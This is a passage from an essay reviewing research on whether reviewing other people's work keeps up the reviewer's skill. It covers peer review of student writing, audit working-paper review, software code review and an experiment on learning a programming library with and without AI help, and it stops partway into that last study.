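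Cho and MacArthur (2011), in *Learning by Reviewing*, randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to three groups. Reviewers rated and commented on other students' papers, readers read the same papers without commenting, and a third group did neither. Everyone then wrote a paper of the same kind on a different topic. The reviewers wrote significantly better papers than either of the other groups. With about 20 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance in a simple comparison, so studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they find.

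Reviewers who pointed out more problems and suggested more solutions also wrote better papers. Doing this may be how reviewing taught them to write better, but good writers may just notice more problems.

A larger experiment with younger pupils supports the contrast between reviewing and reading. In *The Effects of Giving Feedback on the Persuasive Writing*, Philippakos and MacArthur (2016) taught 145 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils the criteria for a persuasive essay, then randomly assigned them to review essays, to read the same essays without evaluating them, or to read stories for a similar amount of time. The reviewers later wrote better essays on a new topic than both other groups. On a delayed test, they still did better than the pupils who had read the essays, but the researchers report no such advantage over those who had read stories. All three groups had learned the criteria, so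 the reviewers' advantage probably came from applying them.

None of these experiments compared reviewing with spending the same time writing. Wu and Schunn (2021), in *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance*, studied both activities in American high-school classes where students gave and received comments and then revised their drafts. Students who made more revisions improved more on their next assignment. So did those who gave more feedback, and their own revisions didn't fully explain this. However, diligent students probably do more of everything. Yu and Schunn (2023) found that learning from giving feedback held up better than learning from receiving it as later assignments became less like the original.

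### What the meta-analyses compared

Meta-analyses combine many such studies by expressing each result in standard deviations. Double, McGrane and Hopfenbeck's 2020 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that peer assessment improved academic performance by 0.31 standard deviations overall. An effect of that size would put the average student who took part at about the 62nd percentile of those who didn't. Clearing House Unterricht's *When students assess each other* (2023) breaks the result down by comparison group:

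| Peer assessment compared with | Effect in standard deviations | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 0.31 | 23 |
| Assessment by a teacher | 0.27 | 31 |
| Self-assessment | 0.23 (not significant) | 10 |

Li, Xiong and colleagues found a similar average gain in 2020, 0.29 across 58 studies. The gain was substantially larger when students had been trained to rate. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* combined 24 studies and found a much larger effect, 0.91, compared with students who got no feedback, though the plausible range was 0.41 to 1.42.

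These averages can't show how much students learn from judging, because students in nearly all the studies also received comments on their own work. Double and colleagues found only four studies in which students assessed others without being assessed themselves, too few for a separate estimate. Their "no assessment" category also combines students in ordinary classes, students who revised alone and students who only read each other's papers. So the meta-analysis can't show whether students learn more from an hour of reviewing than from another hour of writing.

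The effect was also less certain in the best-controlled studies, where researchers randomly assigned individual students to groups. In those studies it was 0.21 and could have been due to chance. All the studies measured academic performance, such as on an exam or essay, so they don't show whether the students became better at finding errors.

### Students who review AI's writing

Students now review text by AI systems as well as by classmates. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), Karjus, Leoste and Õun analysed 2,988 cases in which 283 Estonian students had an AI system comment on an essay and then assessed its comments. The students found the comments helpful more often than not. About a tenth thought the AI unhelpful, and this view became more common late in the semester. The students may have become more discerning, or just tired of the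 exercise. The study had no independent measure of which comments were right.

In *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), students who worked with feedback from both AI and classmates reported becoming better writers. One said the AI had made him "more deliberate and self-aware". Students' impressions of their own progress are weak evidence, especially because people can badly misjudge their own performance.

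Reviewing AI's writing is also hard to separate from producing one's own. In *Product vs. Process* (2025), secondary-school students learning English wrote an article of up to 500 words, using as much or as little chatbot text as they liked, so some could mostly edit while others mostly wrote. Any later difference in skill might only reflect existing differences between the students who chose to edit and those who chose to write.

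Students may also learn different things from AI drafts than from classmates' drafts. Wu and Schunn cite research suggesting that students learn from weak essays with the same faults as their own and from strong essays that serve as models. A fluent AI draft could be a good model, but a beginner may find few of their own mistakes in it.

### People who do badly and judge badly

The best-known evidence that poor performers are poor judges is Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and the student decided whether that part was correct or chose a better wording. Four to six weeks later, the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters came back and marked five other students' tests, estimating how many questions each person had got right.

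| | Bottom quarter (17 students) | Top quarter (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rank on the test (percentile) | 10th | 89th |
| Their own estimate of that rank | 61st | 70th |
| Average correlation between their marks and the true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average error per test they marked | 3.5 questions | 1.8 questions |

After seeing other people's answers, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, which had been too low, but the bottom students did not lower theirs.

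This is less relevant to producing work than it seems, because the grammar test was a test of judging and didn't require students to write any sentences. Marking such a test without an answer key means answering the questions again, so a student who got a question wrong would naturally mark the same wrong answer as right. The result might be weaker for work that is easier to check than to produce. For example, someone who doesn't know how to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051 can still check by hand that 83 and 97 do.

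Kruger and Dunning also ran an experiment that changed people's competence. They gave 140 students ten logic problems of a kind most people find hard. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, since only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule.

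The bottom quarter of participants solved 0.3 of the ten problems on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of all participants, chosen at random, then read a short training packet on how to test the kind of rule used in the problems, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone reviewed their own answers and said which they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, those who had read the packet judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 among those who hadn't.

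Students in the bottom quarter could have scored even higher, about 9.7 on average, by marking every answer as wrong. But the training hadn't simply made everyone pessimistic, because students in the top quarter, whose answers were all right, judged 9.9 of ten correctly after it. The results are good evidence that knowing how to solve a problem helps people judge solutions. But the students got that knowledge by reading about a method, and the experiment doesn't show that they needed practice at solving problems.

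### What the statistical objections affect

Kruger and Dunning's most famous claim is that the least competent people overrate themselves the most. Critics reply that much of this pattern is regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score at an extreme on one measure to score closer to the average on another that is only loosely related to it. The blog post *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021) attributes versions of this objection to Krueger and Mueller (2002), Krajc and Ortmann (2008), and Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020).

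The grammar test shows how this could happen. On average, students guessed that they ranked at the 68th percentile. If every student had guessed exactly 68, nobody would have had more insight than anyone else, but the bottom quarter would have overestimated their rank by 58 points and the top quarter would have underestimated theirs by 21. The real figures were 51 and 19. If people overrate themselves on average, regression alone makes the two groups' errors unequal, whereas Kruger and Dunning had argued that it would make them about equal.

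Noisy tests add to the problem, since some people score in the bottom quarter through bad luck and their higher estimates of their ability are partly right. Dunning replied in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that the effect remains after correction for such noise. It also remained, though somewhat smaller, when other researchers sorted students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the test itself. Critics answered there that differences in insight accounted for only a small part of the pattern in a large online study by Jansen and colleagues. Hiller argued in 2023 that Gignac and Zajenkowski's own result probably came from how they had converted people's answers to an IQ scale.

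This dispute is about how people rate themselves, so it hardly affects the finding that poor performers were worse at marking other people's tests. Any bottom students who had merely been unlucky should have marked well when they came back, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. However, the marking result comes from only 36 people and only just reached statistical significance, and each person's correlation rests on five tests. Comparing only the top and bottom quarters also makes the link look stronger than it would be across all students. And students who hadn't tried hard on the grammar test may not have tried hard at marking either.

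### One body of knowledge with two uses

Kruger and Dunning explain their results by saying that producing a correct answer and recognising one require the same knowledge, so anyone who lacks the first ability will be deficient in the second. Their explanation resembles Ryle's argument about performers and spectators, and in its strong form it has the same difficulty explaining people who can judge what they can't produce. For example, patients with aphasia who spoke ungrammatically could still tell whether many sentences were grammatical.

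A more modest view is that the two skills partly overlap. A writer and a reviewer both need to know what a good essay requires and what usually goes wrong, such as forgetting to answer the opposing view. The writer also has to plan the essay and find the words, while the reviewer has to follow someone else's reasoning. On this view, training in either skill helps the other to the extent that it teaches what they share. This fits the experiment by Philippakos and MacArthur, in which pupils who had reviewed persuasive essays did more to address the opposing position in their own.

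On this account, people who only review should keep the shared knowledge as long as they go on using it, even if they become slow and clumsy at producing. But much would depend on how they review. The students who read papers without commenting on them learned less than the reviewers, and an engineer who skims code and approves it is more like those readers. Reviewers might also forget problems that seldom appear in the work they check. For example, someone who reviews only an AI's code may rarely see some of the mistakes that programmers find every day in their own code.

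### Why beginners' gains don't show that experts keep their skill

Gan's formula for the growth of judging skill includes a loss each period and a gain from producing, but nothing for reviewing. The shared-knowledge account would add a gain from reviewing, $R$. For someone who produces nothing, the formula then becomes

$$s_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,s_t + R$$

The same amount of reviewing can improve a beginner but be too little to maintain an expert's skill. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each year and gain 5 points from a year of reviewing. A beginner with 20 points loses 2 and gains 5, ending the year with 23. An expert with 80 points loses 8 and gains 5, ending with 77. If both go on like this, they will end up near 50 points, where the yearly loss equals the gain.

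These numbers are invented, and skills that people have practised for decades may fade much more slowly. If the loss were 5% a year, for example, reviewing would be enough to maintain a skill of 100 points. But a study of beginners can't distinguish between these cases, because the beginner improves in both. Lundstrom and Baker found a clear advantage to giving feedback among beginners but not among the intermediate students as a whole, which gives some reason for caution. They suggest that more advanced students may be developing skills that take longer than a semester to improve.

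The students in these experiments also hadn't given up writing, unlike an engineer who has stopped writing code. The students who gave feedback in Lundstrom and Baker's study were enrolled in a writing class, and any writing they did there may have maintained abilities that reviewing didn't exercise.

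## Knowledge of how errors arise: auditors and financial misstatements

Auditors spend much of their working lives checking accounts that other people prepared. Independence rules bar them from preparing the accounts they audit, since they would then be checking their own work. They must therefore keep up any skill they have at finding mistakes in a client's books without doing that client's bookkeeping. Within an audit, junior auditors produce working papers by testing the client's figures and writing up the results, and more senior auditors review those papers. This division of work has let researchers compare auditors who still do the detailed work with auditors who mostly review it.

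An auditor gathers evidence about a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what accounting rules require, such as a wrong amount, an investment in the wrong category or a missing note about a lawsuit. It is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Misstatements can be accidental (errors) or deliberate (fraud). A clerk who misreads a date and a director who wants to meet a target could both record January's sales in December, but the director may also forge the delivery notes to hide the misstatement.

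### Knowing which errors are likely

Auditors can't check every transaction, so they need some idea of where the mistakes will be. Suppose that a shop's profit margin has jumped since last year. The shop may have raised its prices, but it may also have counted too much unsold stock or left out some suppliers' invoices. The probability of each cause depends on how well it fits the evidence and on how common it is:

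$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{cause})\times P(\text{cause})$$

Suppose 2% of such shops overcount their stock, which always produces a jump like this one, and 6% leave out invoices, which does so half the time. (These percentages are invented.) Missing invoices are then the more likely cause, by 3 to 2, although overcounted stock fits the evidence better. An auditor who knows what each error does to the accounts, but not how often it happens, would wrongly check the stock count first.

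Libby and Frederick (1990) found in *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings* that experienced auditors knew of more possible errors and had a better idea of how often each occurs and how it affects the accounts. *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge* (1992) reports that they can also recall more unusual errors. They could have learned all this from other people's mistakes, without keeping a company's books themselves.

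Years on the job are only a rough guide to this knowledge. Bonner and Lewis (1990), in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, tested auditors on several audit tasks and measured their knowledge, ability and general experience. The more experienced auditors did better on average, but specific knowledge and innate ability explained the differences between individuals better than experience did. Two auditors with ten years' experience may therefore differ a great deal, depending on what they learned in that time.

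What people learn from a year of auditing seems to depend partly on what they knew at the start. New auditors often lack the profession's basic categories for errors, such as where in the business an error arose (e.g. sales or payroll) and how it distorted the records (e.g. by including a transaction that never happened or omitting one that did). In an experiment reported in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* (Bonner, Libby and Nelson, 1997), people who were first taught such categories learned more from experience about how often errors occur. As with the chick sexers' one-page instruction sheet, a little explanation made the cases more useful.

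Well-organised knowledge can also hinder auditors. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) point out that auditors group errors in memory mainly by what went wrong, whereas audit plans usually cover the business one part at a time. An auditor planning payroll work may then have trouble recalling how often payroll errors occur, despite having seen many of them.

### Industry specialists

Large audit firms organise much of their work by industry, so some auditors mostly see banks and others mostly see hospitals or manufacturers. *What do industry-specialist auditors know?* (Solomon, Shields and Whittington, 1999) is the usual reference on what this teaches them. *Auditor performance variation* (2008) cites it for the view that specialists gain industry knowledge from both training and work, and adds that this knowledge helps them outperform non-specialists on a range of tasks in their industry.

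The advantage can disappear when specialists leave their industry. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, asked auditors to find errors inside and outside their specialisation, and they were not effective outside it. Hammersley (2003), in *Pattern Identification and Industry-Specialist Auditors*, gave auditors clues that together pointed to a misstatement. Specialists in the relevant industry could work out the misstatement from only some of the clues, while specialists in another industry missed it even with all of them.

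These auditors had all practised doing audits, but that practice alone didn't make them good at finding errors in an unfamiliar industry. They seem to have needed to know what usually goes wrong there. A programmer who has written websites for years may have a similar problem when reviewing the software for a medical device.

Not all the evidence agrees. A field study described by North Carolina State University found that when an audit office specialises in some industries, the quality of its audits improves in other industries too. But an office can pass work to whichever colleague knows most about it, while an auditor in an experiment can't. Some audit tasks are also much the same across industries.

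### Seniors and managers

In an audit firm, staff auditors do most of the basic tests. Seniors supervise them on site and review their working papers, and managers then review the papers again. Managers spend more than half their time on review, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*. Like engineers who have stopped writing code, most managers once did the work they now check but roughly speaking no longer do it.

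In 1994 Robert Ramsay reported that seniors were better than managers at finding mechanical errors in working papers, while managers were better at finding conceptual errors. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) explains the two types. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation, or a number copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. Anyone who checks can see that it is wrong, and finding it takes little judgement. A conceptual error is a misuse of an audit procedure or a misreading of its results, as when a test turns up a problem and the auditor doesn't follow it up.

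Owhoso and colleagues found the same pattern among seniors and managers working in their own industries. In *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, Harding and Trotman (1999) found it one rank lower, with staff auditors doing better than seniors on mechanical errors and seniors doing better than staff on conceptual ones.

This is among the closest tests there are of what people lose and gain when they move from doing work to reviewing it. Managers were worse at finding errors that depend on close attention to detail, but better at finding errors that require more judgement. A general loss of skill would have made them worse at both. This matters for the argument that reviewers' skills decay, because "the ability to spot subtle errors" may be several abilities that change in different directions.

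But the managers may not have lost any skill. None of these studies followed the same people as they were promoted, and firms may promote seniors who are already good at spotting conceptual problems. Managers may also check the arithmetic less because they expect seniors to have checked it. Professional guidance has advised seniors to concentrate on mechanical errors and managers on conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman describe the change as a move towards "a more conceptual review template", which sounds more like a change in what people look for than a loss of skill. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) also found that seniors and managers differ in how extensively they review and in what they expect the next reviewer to care about.

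Staff auditors were better than seniors at finding mechanical errors, even though seniors have usually spent more total time on detailed testing, which they did before they were promoted. This is some evidence that the skill does not simply build up with practice. It may fade within a few years, or the seniors may have been focusing on other things. Researchers could separate these explanations by paying managers for each mechanical error they found. If managers then caught up with seniors, they still had the skill.

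In *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, Bamber and Ramsay (1997) asked 35 managers and 39 seniors to review a realistic set of working papers, and told half of them to specialise in one type of error. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate than those who looked for every type, and they took longer. Evidently, telling people to ignore other kinds of error isn't enough to make them find more of one kind. But if the specialised managers looked for conceptual errors, as the guidance advised, the experiment didn't test how well managers do when they set out to find mechanical ones.

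Auditors of different ranks complement each other as reviewers. Harding and Trotman combined the results of individual reviewers into pairs and found that pairing a staff auditor with a senior caught more errors than pairing two seniors or two staff auditors. Bamber and Ramsay likewise found that a senior's and a manager's reviews were more effective together than either was alone. A software team might get a similar benefit if a veteran who only reviews code and a colleague who still writes it both checked the same change.

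Even so, reviewers in these experiments rarely detect more than 50% of errors, according to Gold and colleagues, although industry specialists in the study by Owhoso and colleagues caught 75% of the errors common in their industry. Reviewers are also overconfident in their judgements of errors, and *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found no difference in overconfidence between staff and seniors.

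### Preparing working papers before reviewing them

Comparisons between ranks can't separate the effect of doing the work from the effects of age, promotion and role. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to either prepare or review working papers. Audit firms had begun sending basic tests to distant service centres, and she wanted to know whether new auditors who no longer did these tests would become worse reviewers.

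Her results come from 67 master's students in accounting, who had about seven weeks' audit experience on average. The experiment had two stages:

1. Half of the students carried out tests on a fictional company's investments and recorded the results. The other half reviewed the same tests, already completed by somebody else. Everyone then answered three questions about the task and saw the correct answers.
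2. All the students reviewed the working papers of a second fictional company, which contained five mechanical and three conceptual seeded errors. In one of the mechanical errors, for example, a proposed correction had its debit and credit the wrong way round. In one of the conceptual errors, the auditor had checked what an investment cost but not what it was worth at the end of the year, and had signed off both.

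Some students worked alone. Others shared the room with a woman playing an audit manager, who was busy with something else. These students were told that she would not review their work.

| First task and setting | Students | Mechanical errors found (of 5) | Conceptual errors found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, alone | 18 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reviewed, manager in the room | 16 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
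| Prepared, alone | 19 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Prepared, manager in the room | 14 | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Carrasco concludes that preparing the tests helped students find mechanical errors. Preparers found an average of 0.64 mechanical errors each, and reviewers found 0.35. But the whole advantage comes from the 14 students who prepared with a manager in the room. Together they found 16 mechanical errors. The 19 who prepared alone found only five, slightly fewer per person than those who reviewed alone. Carrasco had predicted that a manager's presence would help most on a familiar task, because people concentrate harder when they feel they might be evaluated. That explanation may be right, but the result comes from only 14 people and needs to be replicated.

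Preparing had no measurable effect on how well students found conceptual errors. This fits poorly with the theory behind the study, in which evaluating is a higher skill built on the lower skill of carrying out a procedure. If the theory were right, students who had never carried out the procedure should also have had more trouble finding conceptual errors, which need the most judgement.

The comparison may also have understated the value of reviewing, because the students who reviewed in the first stage practised on papers with no seeded errors. They might have learned more by reviewing flawed papers and then finding out what they had missed. The task was probably too hard as well, since the average student found only one of the eight errors. Carrasco's measure also ignored false alarms. Her experiment is still one of the few that randomly assigned students to produce or review work and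 then measured how well they detected errors. It gives limited support to the claim that producing work helps beginners find errors, and only for the errors that require the least judgement.

### Why fraud is harder

Knowing how often errors occur, and why, helps auditors less with fraud. A clerk who copies a number wrongly doesn't try to hide it, and clerks make the same slips in one company after another. People who commit fraud choose a method they hope the auditor won't notice, and they may have an innocent explanation ready. If they deliberately record sales in the wrong month, an auditor who knows that companies often do this by mistake may be quicker to believe them.

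Auditors also get little practice with material fraud. In a 1989 survey by James Loebbecke and colleagues, few audit partners had encountered many cases. If one audit in 200 involved a material fraud, an auditor who worked on ten audits a year for thirty years would encounter one or two, and might miss them. Even with good feedback, auditors can't learn much from so few cases.

Knowledge gained elsewhere, such as from studying old cases, might partly make up for this. Tirta and Sholihin (2004), in *The Effects of Experience and Task Specific Knowledge*, gave a fraud case to 64 auditors and 42 students and found that task-specific knowledge helped them assess it.

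Figures on how frauds are discovered seem to show that auditors are very bad at finding them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly collects cases from its members, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). In an older edition, described by The American Genius, external audits uncovered only 3% of the frauds, while 7% were discovered by accident.

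That 3% isn't a catch rate. A catch rate would count only frauds that were large enough to matter and were present in accounts an auditor had examined, and it would include frauds nobody has discovered. The median loss in the 2026 report was $104,000, too little to be material in a large company's accounts, so an auditor could do the job properly and never see a typical case. A fifth of the cases cost more than $1 million, though, so some were large enough to matter. The typical fraud lasted 12 months, which gives an annual audit about one chance to find it before someone else does.

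### Who does the junior work

Firms began moving basic audit work away from new auditors before AI could do it. According to Carrasco, firms estimated in 2011 that service centres did about 5% of the hours on American audits, and expected this to rise to 8–10%. The centres sent requests to confirm bank balances, checked that totals added up and compared investment prices with outside sources. Greg Scates, then deputy chief auditor of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, worried that new auditors were missing "basic blocking and tackling". In 2015 the regulator treated the share of audit work done in service centres as a possible indicator of audit quality.

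AI systems are well suited to the same tasks. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that they are making Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC reconsider how they train graduates. *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of PwC in Britain predicted that professional firms would start hiring more young people again. But hiring figures are little guide to what the new recruits will learn, because a firm could take on more graduates than ever and have them check an AI's working papers from their first week.

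In November 2026, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on auditors' independence when they use technology, including AI (Umesh, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, 2026). The regulator doesn't ban AI, but warns that auditors can compromise their objectivity by sharing AI findings with the companies they audit (Wraight, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, 2026). A company that acted on those findings could end up with accounts its auditor had helped to shape.

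Firms that want trainees to keep some practice at preparing working papers could have them do a sample of tests by hand before they see the AI's version. If Carrasco's result holds up, it would also matter whether a manager was in the room. Experienced auditors increasingly review working papers from home or another office, so a trainee may do the tests by hand and still miss whatever the manager's presence added.

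## Familiarity with the work: reviewers of software code

Programmers often review changes to code that they also work on, whereas independence rules stop auditors from preparing the accounts they check. In a code review, a programmer submits a proposed change, and one or more colleagues read it on screen with the altered lines highlighted and comment on particular lines. The programmer then revises or defends the change until the reviewers approve it. Bosu, Greiler and Bird report in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* that more than 50,000 Microsoft employees worked this way in January 2015.

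Catching bugs is only part of a reviewer's job. Finding defects was the main motivation for code review at Microsoft, but Bird and Bacchelli's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found that reviews were less about defects than expected. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford's *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that this figure measures the share of comments about bugs, not the share of bugs found. A reviewer could find every bug in a change and still have a low percentage if they also suggested twenty clearer names.

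### Skill, local knowledge and recent practice

A programmer who has worked on one product for ten years usually has general programming skill, knows that product's code, and has written some code this week. Each of these could help a reviewer find different bugs, though people tend to call them all "experience".

Suppose a change adds a function that calculates the average price of an order. A reviewer with general skill may notice that the function crashes if the order is empty. One who knows the rest of the program may notice that prices are stored in pence, so the average is wrong by a factor of 100. One who used the function's underlying library last week may remember that the library returns nothing, without warning, when the network is slow.

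An engineer who moves to another team loses local knowledge but keeps other experience, including recent practice at writing code. If the engineer instead stops writing code but continues to review the same product, only the recent practice is lost, at least at first. Evidence that "experienced" reviewers do better is therefore relevant to this second case only if it separates recent practice from local knowledge and other experience.

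### Who makes useful comments

Bosu and colleagues studied 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They first asked seven developers to rate the usefulness of comments on their own code, then labelled more comments themselves and trained a program to classify the rest. The program's best predictor was whether the code's author later made a change within a line of the comment. About 89% of the comments the program classified as useful were useful according to the researchers' and developers' ratings.

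Reviewers who had reviewed a file before made useful comments 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the project, compared with 32% to 37% for people reviewing a file for the first time. Usefulness rose over roughly the first five reviews of a file and then levelled off.

Having changed the file before mattered less. It raised the share of useful comments by between 4 and 11 percentage points in four projects, and by only one point in the fifth. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. If reviewers needed regular practice at writing the code they review, those who had changed it ten times should have done better.

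Bosu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the difference between reviewing code and changing it. Many teams let new developers review code before they may change it, so someone making a first change to a file has probably reviewed it already. This makes the effects of reviewing and changing hard to separate, and developers were not randomly assigned to either.

The results for time at the company were similar. In four of the five projects, the share of new employees' comments that were useful was lowest in their first three months, rose during the first year and then stayed about level. Microsoft's new developers could presumably program when they arrived, so much of what they learned in that year was probably how the product worked and what their colleagues expected.

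All these figures measure the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful, not a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. A reviewer who makes only one comment, a useful one, and misses nine bugs scores 100%. Questions also lower this share, because developers rated comments that only asked how the code worked as not useful, and newcomers have more reason to ask. So first-time reviewers might find nearly as many bugs as others and still have a much lower share of useful comments.

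### Reviewing a module without writing it

Bugs that users later run into are a better test of whether reviewers caught what mattered. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) counted these bugs in six releases of two large open-source systems: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services. The researchers looked at who had written and reviewed changes to each module in the six months before a release.

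Between 67% and 86% of the people who contributed to a typical module had reviewed changes to it but written none. Depending on the release, between 18% and about half of these reviewers were on the project's official list of core developers.

Thongtanunam and colleagues then classed each person as a major or minor author of a module, depending on whether they had written more than 5% of its changes, and classed reviewers in the same way. Modules in which programmers had to fix defects within two months of release tended to have more people who had written and reviewed little, while modules without such defects tended to have more people who had written little but reviewed a lot. In five of the six releases, the link between defects and people who had done little of either held after the researchers allowed for the module's size, how much it had changed and how scattered the changes were.

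This is encouraging for reviewers who don't write the code they review. But a person who only reviewed one module may have been writing another module of the same system that week, or may have written the reviewed module a year earlier. The record of these reviewers suggests that someone can know a piece of code well enough to review it without having recently written it, but it can't show what would happen to someone who stopped writing code altogether.

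The 5% threshold is also a problem when many people work on a module. If thirty people share the work equally, each does about 3% of it and all count as minor. A high share of minor contributors may therefore partly reflect a large number of contributors, which can itself cause defects when people misunderstand each other's changes. The researchers had to leave the number of contributors out of their main analysis because it was too closely correlated with the shares they were studying. The problem is serious in OpenStack, where modules had 17 to 32 contributors on average. It is milder in Qt, where the average was six to eight and the link with defects was at least as strong.

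### Inspectors and planted defects

In an experiment, researchers know where the defects are, so they can tell which ones a reviewer missed. *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (Carver, 2003) brings together many small experiments of this kind. Most of the inspectors checked requirements documents (descriptions of what a program should do) rather than code.

Four of the experiments took place in Brazil, two with undergraduates and the others with graduate students and professionals. The participants inspected descriptions of two systems, one of which controls a parking garage. In one experiment with undergraduates, those using a checklist found 16% of the defects in the parking-garage document and 8% of those in the other. The most experienced group, also using a checklist, found 18% and 16%. When members of that group used a detailed step-by-step procedure instead,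 they found 9% and 10%. Carver suspects that detailed instructions help beginners but hinder people who already have their own methods.

Having reviewed more requirements documents did not help the Brazilian inspectors find more defects, and in most cases neither did experience of inspecting software. Experience of reviewing made a large difference at Microsoft, but reviewers there had gained it on the same file they were reviewing, while the Brazilian inspectors were reading about systems they didn't know. Both results would make sense if much of what people gain from reviewing is knowledge of the particular thing they review.

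Carver most strongly recommends a background in testing. Testers try to make a program fail, and he argues that this takes the same kind of analysis as inspecting a document. The inspectors also differed in ways that had little to do with software. All the Brazilians were reading in English, and in most cases those who read it better found more defects.

In 2002, Stefan Biffl and Michael Halling also examined how inspectors' capability affected their results, in an experiment with 177 undergraduates in Vienna. They compared a checklist with techniques that gave inspectors a scenario to work through, and found that a scenario helped inspectors find the most severe defects. Undergraduates differ far less in programming experience than professionals do, so the study is better evidence about inspection techniques than about the effect of years of writing code. Carver's experiments were often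 small, and he treated his conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

### Tracing, explaining and writing code

Researchers who study beginners have looked more directly at whether skill at reading code is related to skill at writing it. They usually test three abilities. Tracing means working through a program by hand to determine what it does. A student who correctly traces a program that adds up the odd numbers in the list 3, 5, 2 gets 8. Explaining means describing the program's overall purpose ("it adds up the odd numbers") instead of paraphrasing each line. Writing means producing such a program from a description.

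To notice that a program adds up the odd numbers when it should add up the even ones, a reviewer has to work out what the program does and compare that with what it is for. In a 2006 study by Raymond Lister and colleagues, academics nearly always explained a piece of code by its overall purpose. The researchers concluded that explaining code this way is an intermediate skill that beginners have to acquire.

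*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed an exam that students took after one semester. Students who traced or explained code better also tended to write it better. Together, scores for tracing loops and explaining code accounted for 46% of the variation in writing scores. *Further evidence of a relationship between explaining, tracing and writing skills* (2009) describes a replication at another university, where students had learned a different programming language, Python.

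These correlations don't show that writing code teaches people to read it. Students who are good at logic, or who come to class, will probably do better at everything on the exam. Suppose a general aptitude for programming affects both reading and writing, and neither skill affects the other. Then

$$r_{\text{reading, writing}} = r_{\text{aptitude, reading}} \times r_{\text{aptitude, writing}}$$

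If both correlations on the right were 0.8, reading and writing scores would correlate at 0.64, and each would account for 41% of the variation in the other. That is close to the figure from the exam, and it would arise even if learning one skill did not improve the other.

The influence could also run the other way, from reading to writing. Many of the researchers believe that the skills form a hierarchy, with tracing near the bottom and writing at the top, so that students learn to write by first learning to read. That would not support the idea that reviewers must write. The evidence for a strict hierarchy is disputed, however. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, tested the idea again because they thought the original study was too small to support it firmly.

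Among developers, too, skill at finding defects goes with skill at modifying code. In *Checklist Based Reading's Influence on a Developer's Understanding*, McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues had developers inspect a program with a checklist and then modify it. Success at the two tasks was correlated. The inspection came first, so it may have prepared the developers to modify the program, as commenting on essays seems to prepare students to write them. But the better programmers may simply have done better at both.

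Randomly assigning beginners either to trace code or to write it would help to separate these explanations.

### Learning a library with and without AI

The experiment with the Trio library, which Shen and Tamkin ran at Anthropic and published in January 2026, did assign its 52 engineers at random, but for a different comparison, between working with an AI assistant and working without one. Trio is for programs that handle several tasks at once, such as waiting for replies from different websites.

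The session had four parts:

1. Everyone did a ten-minute warm-up exercise without AI.
2. They had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, starting from some code and a short explanation of the concepts. One group could use an assistant that saw their code and could write a correct solution whenever they asked.
3. Everyone took a 25-minute quiz without AI. It concentrated on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the concepts behind Trio.
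4. They filled in a short survey.

The engineers knew there would be a quiz, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could. Those with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The sample was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are closest to a reviewer's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could have been chance.

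Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people who had AI by how they used it:

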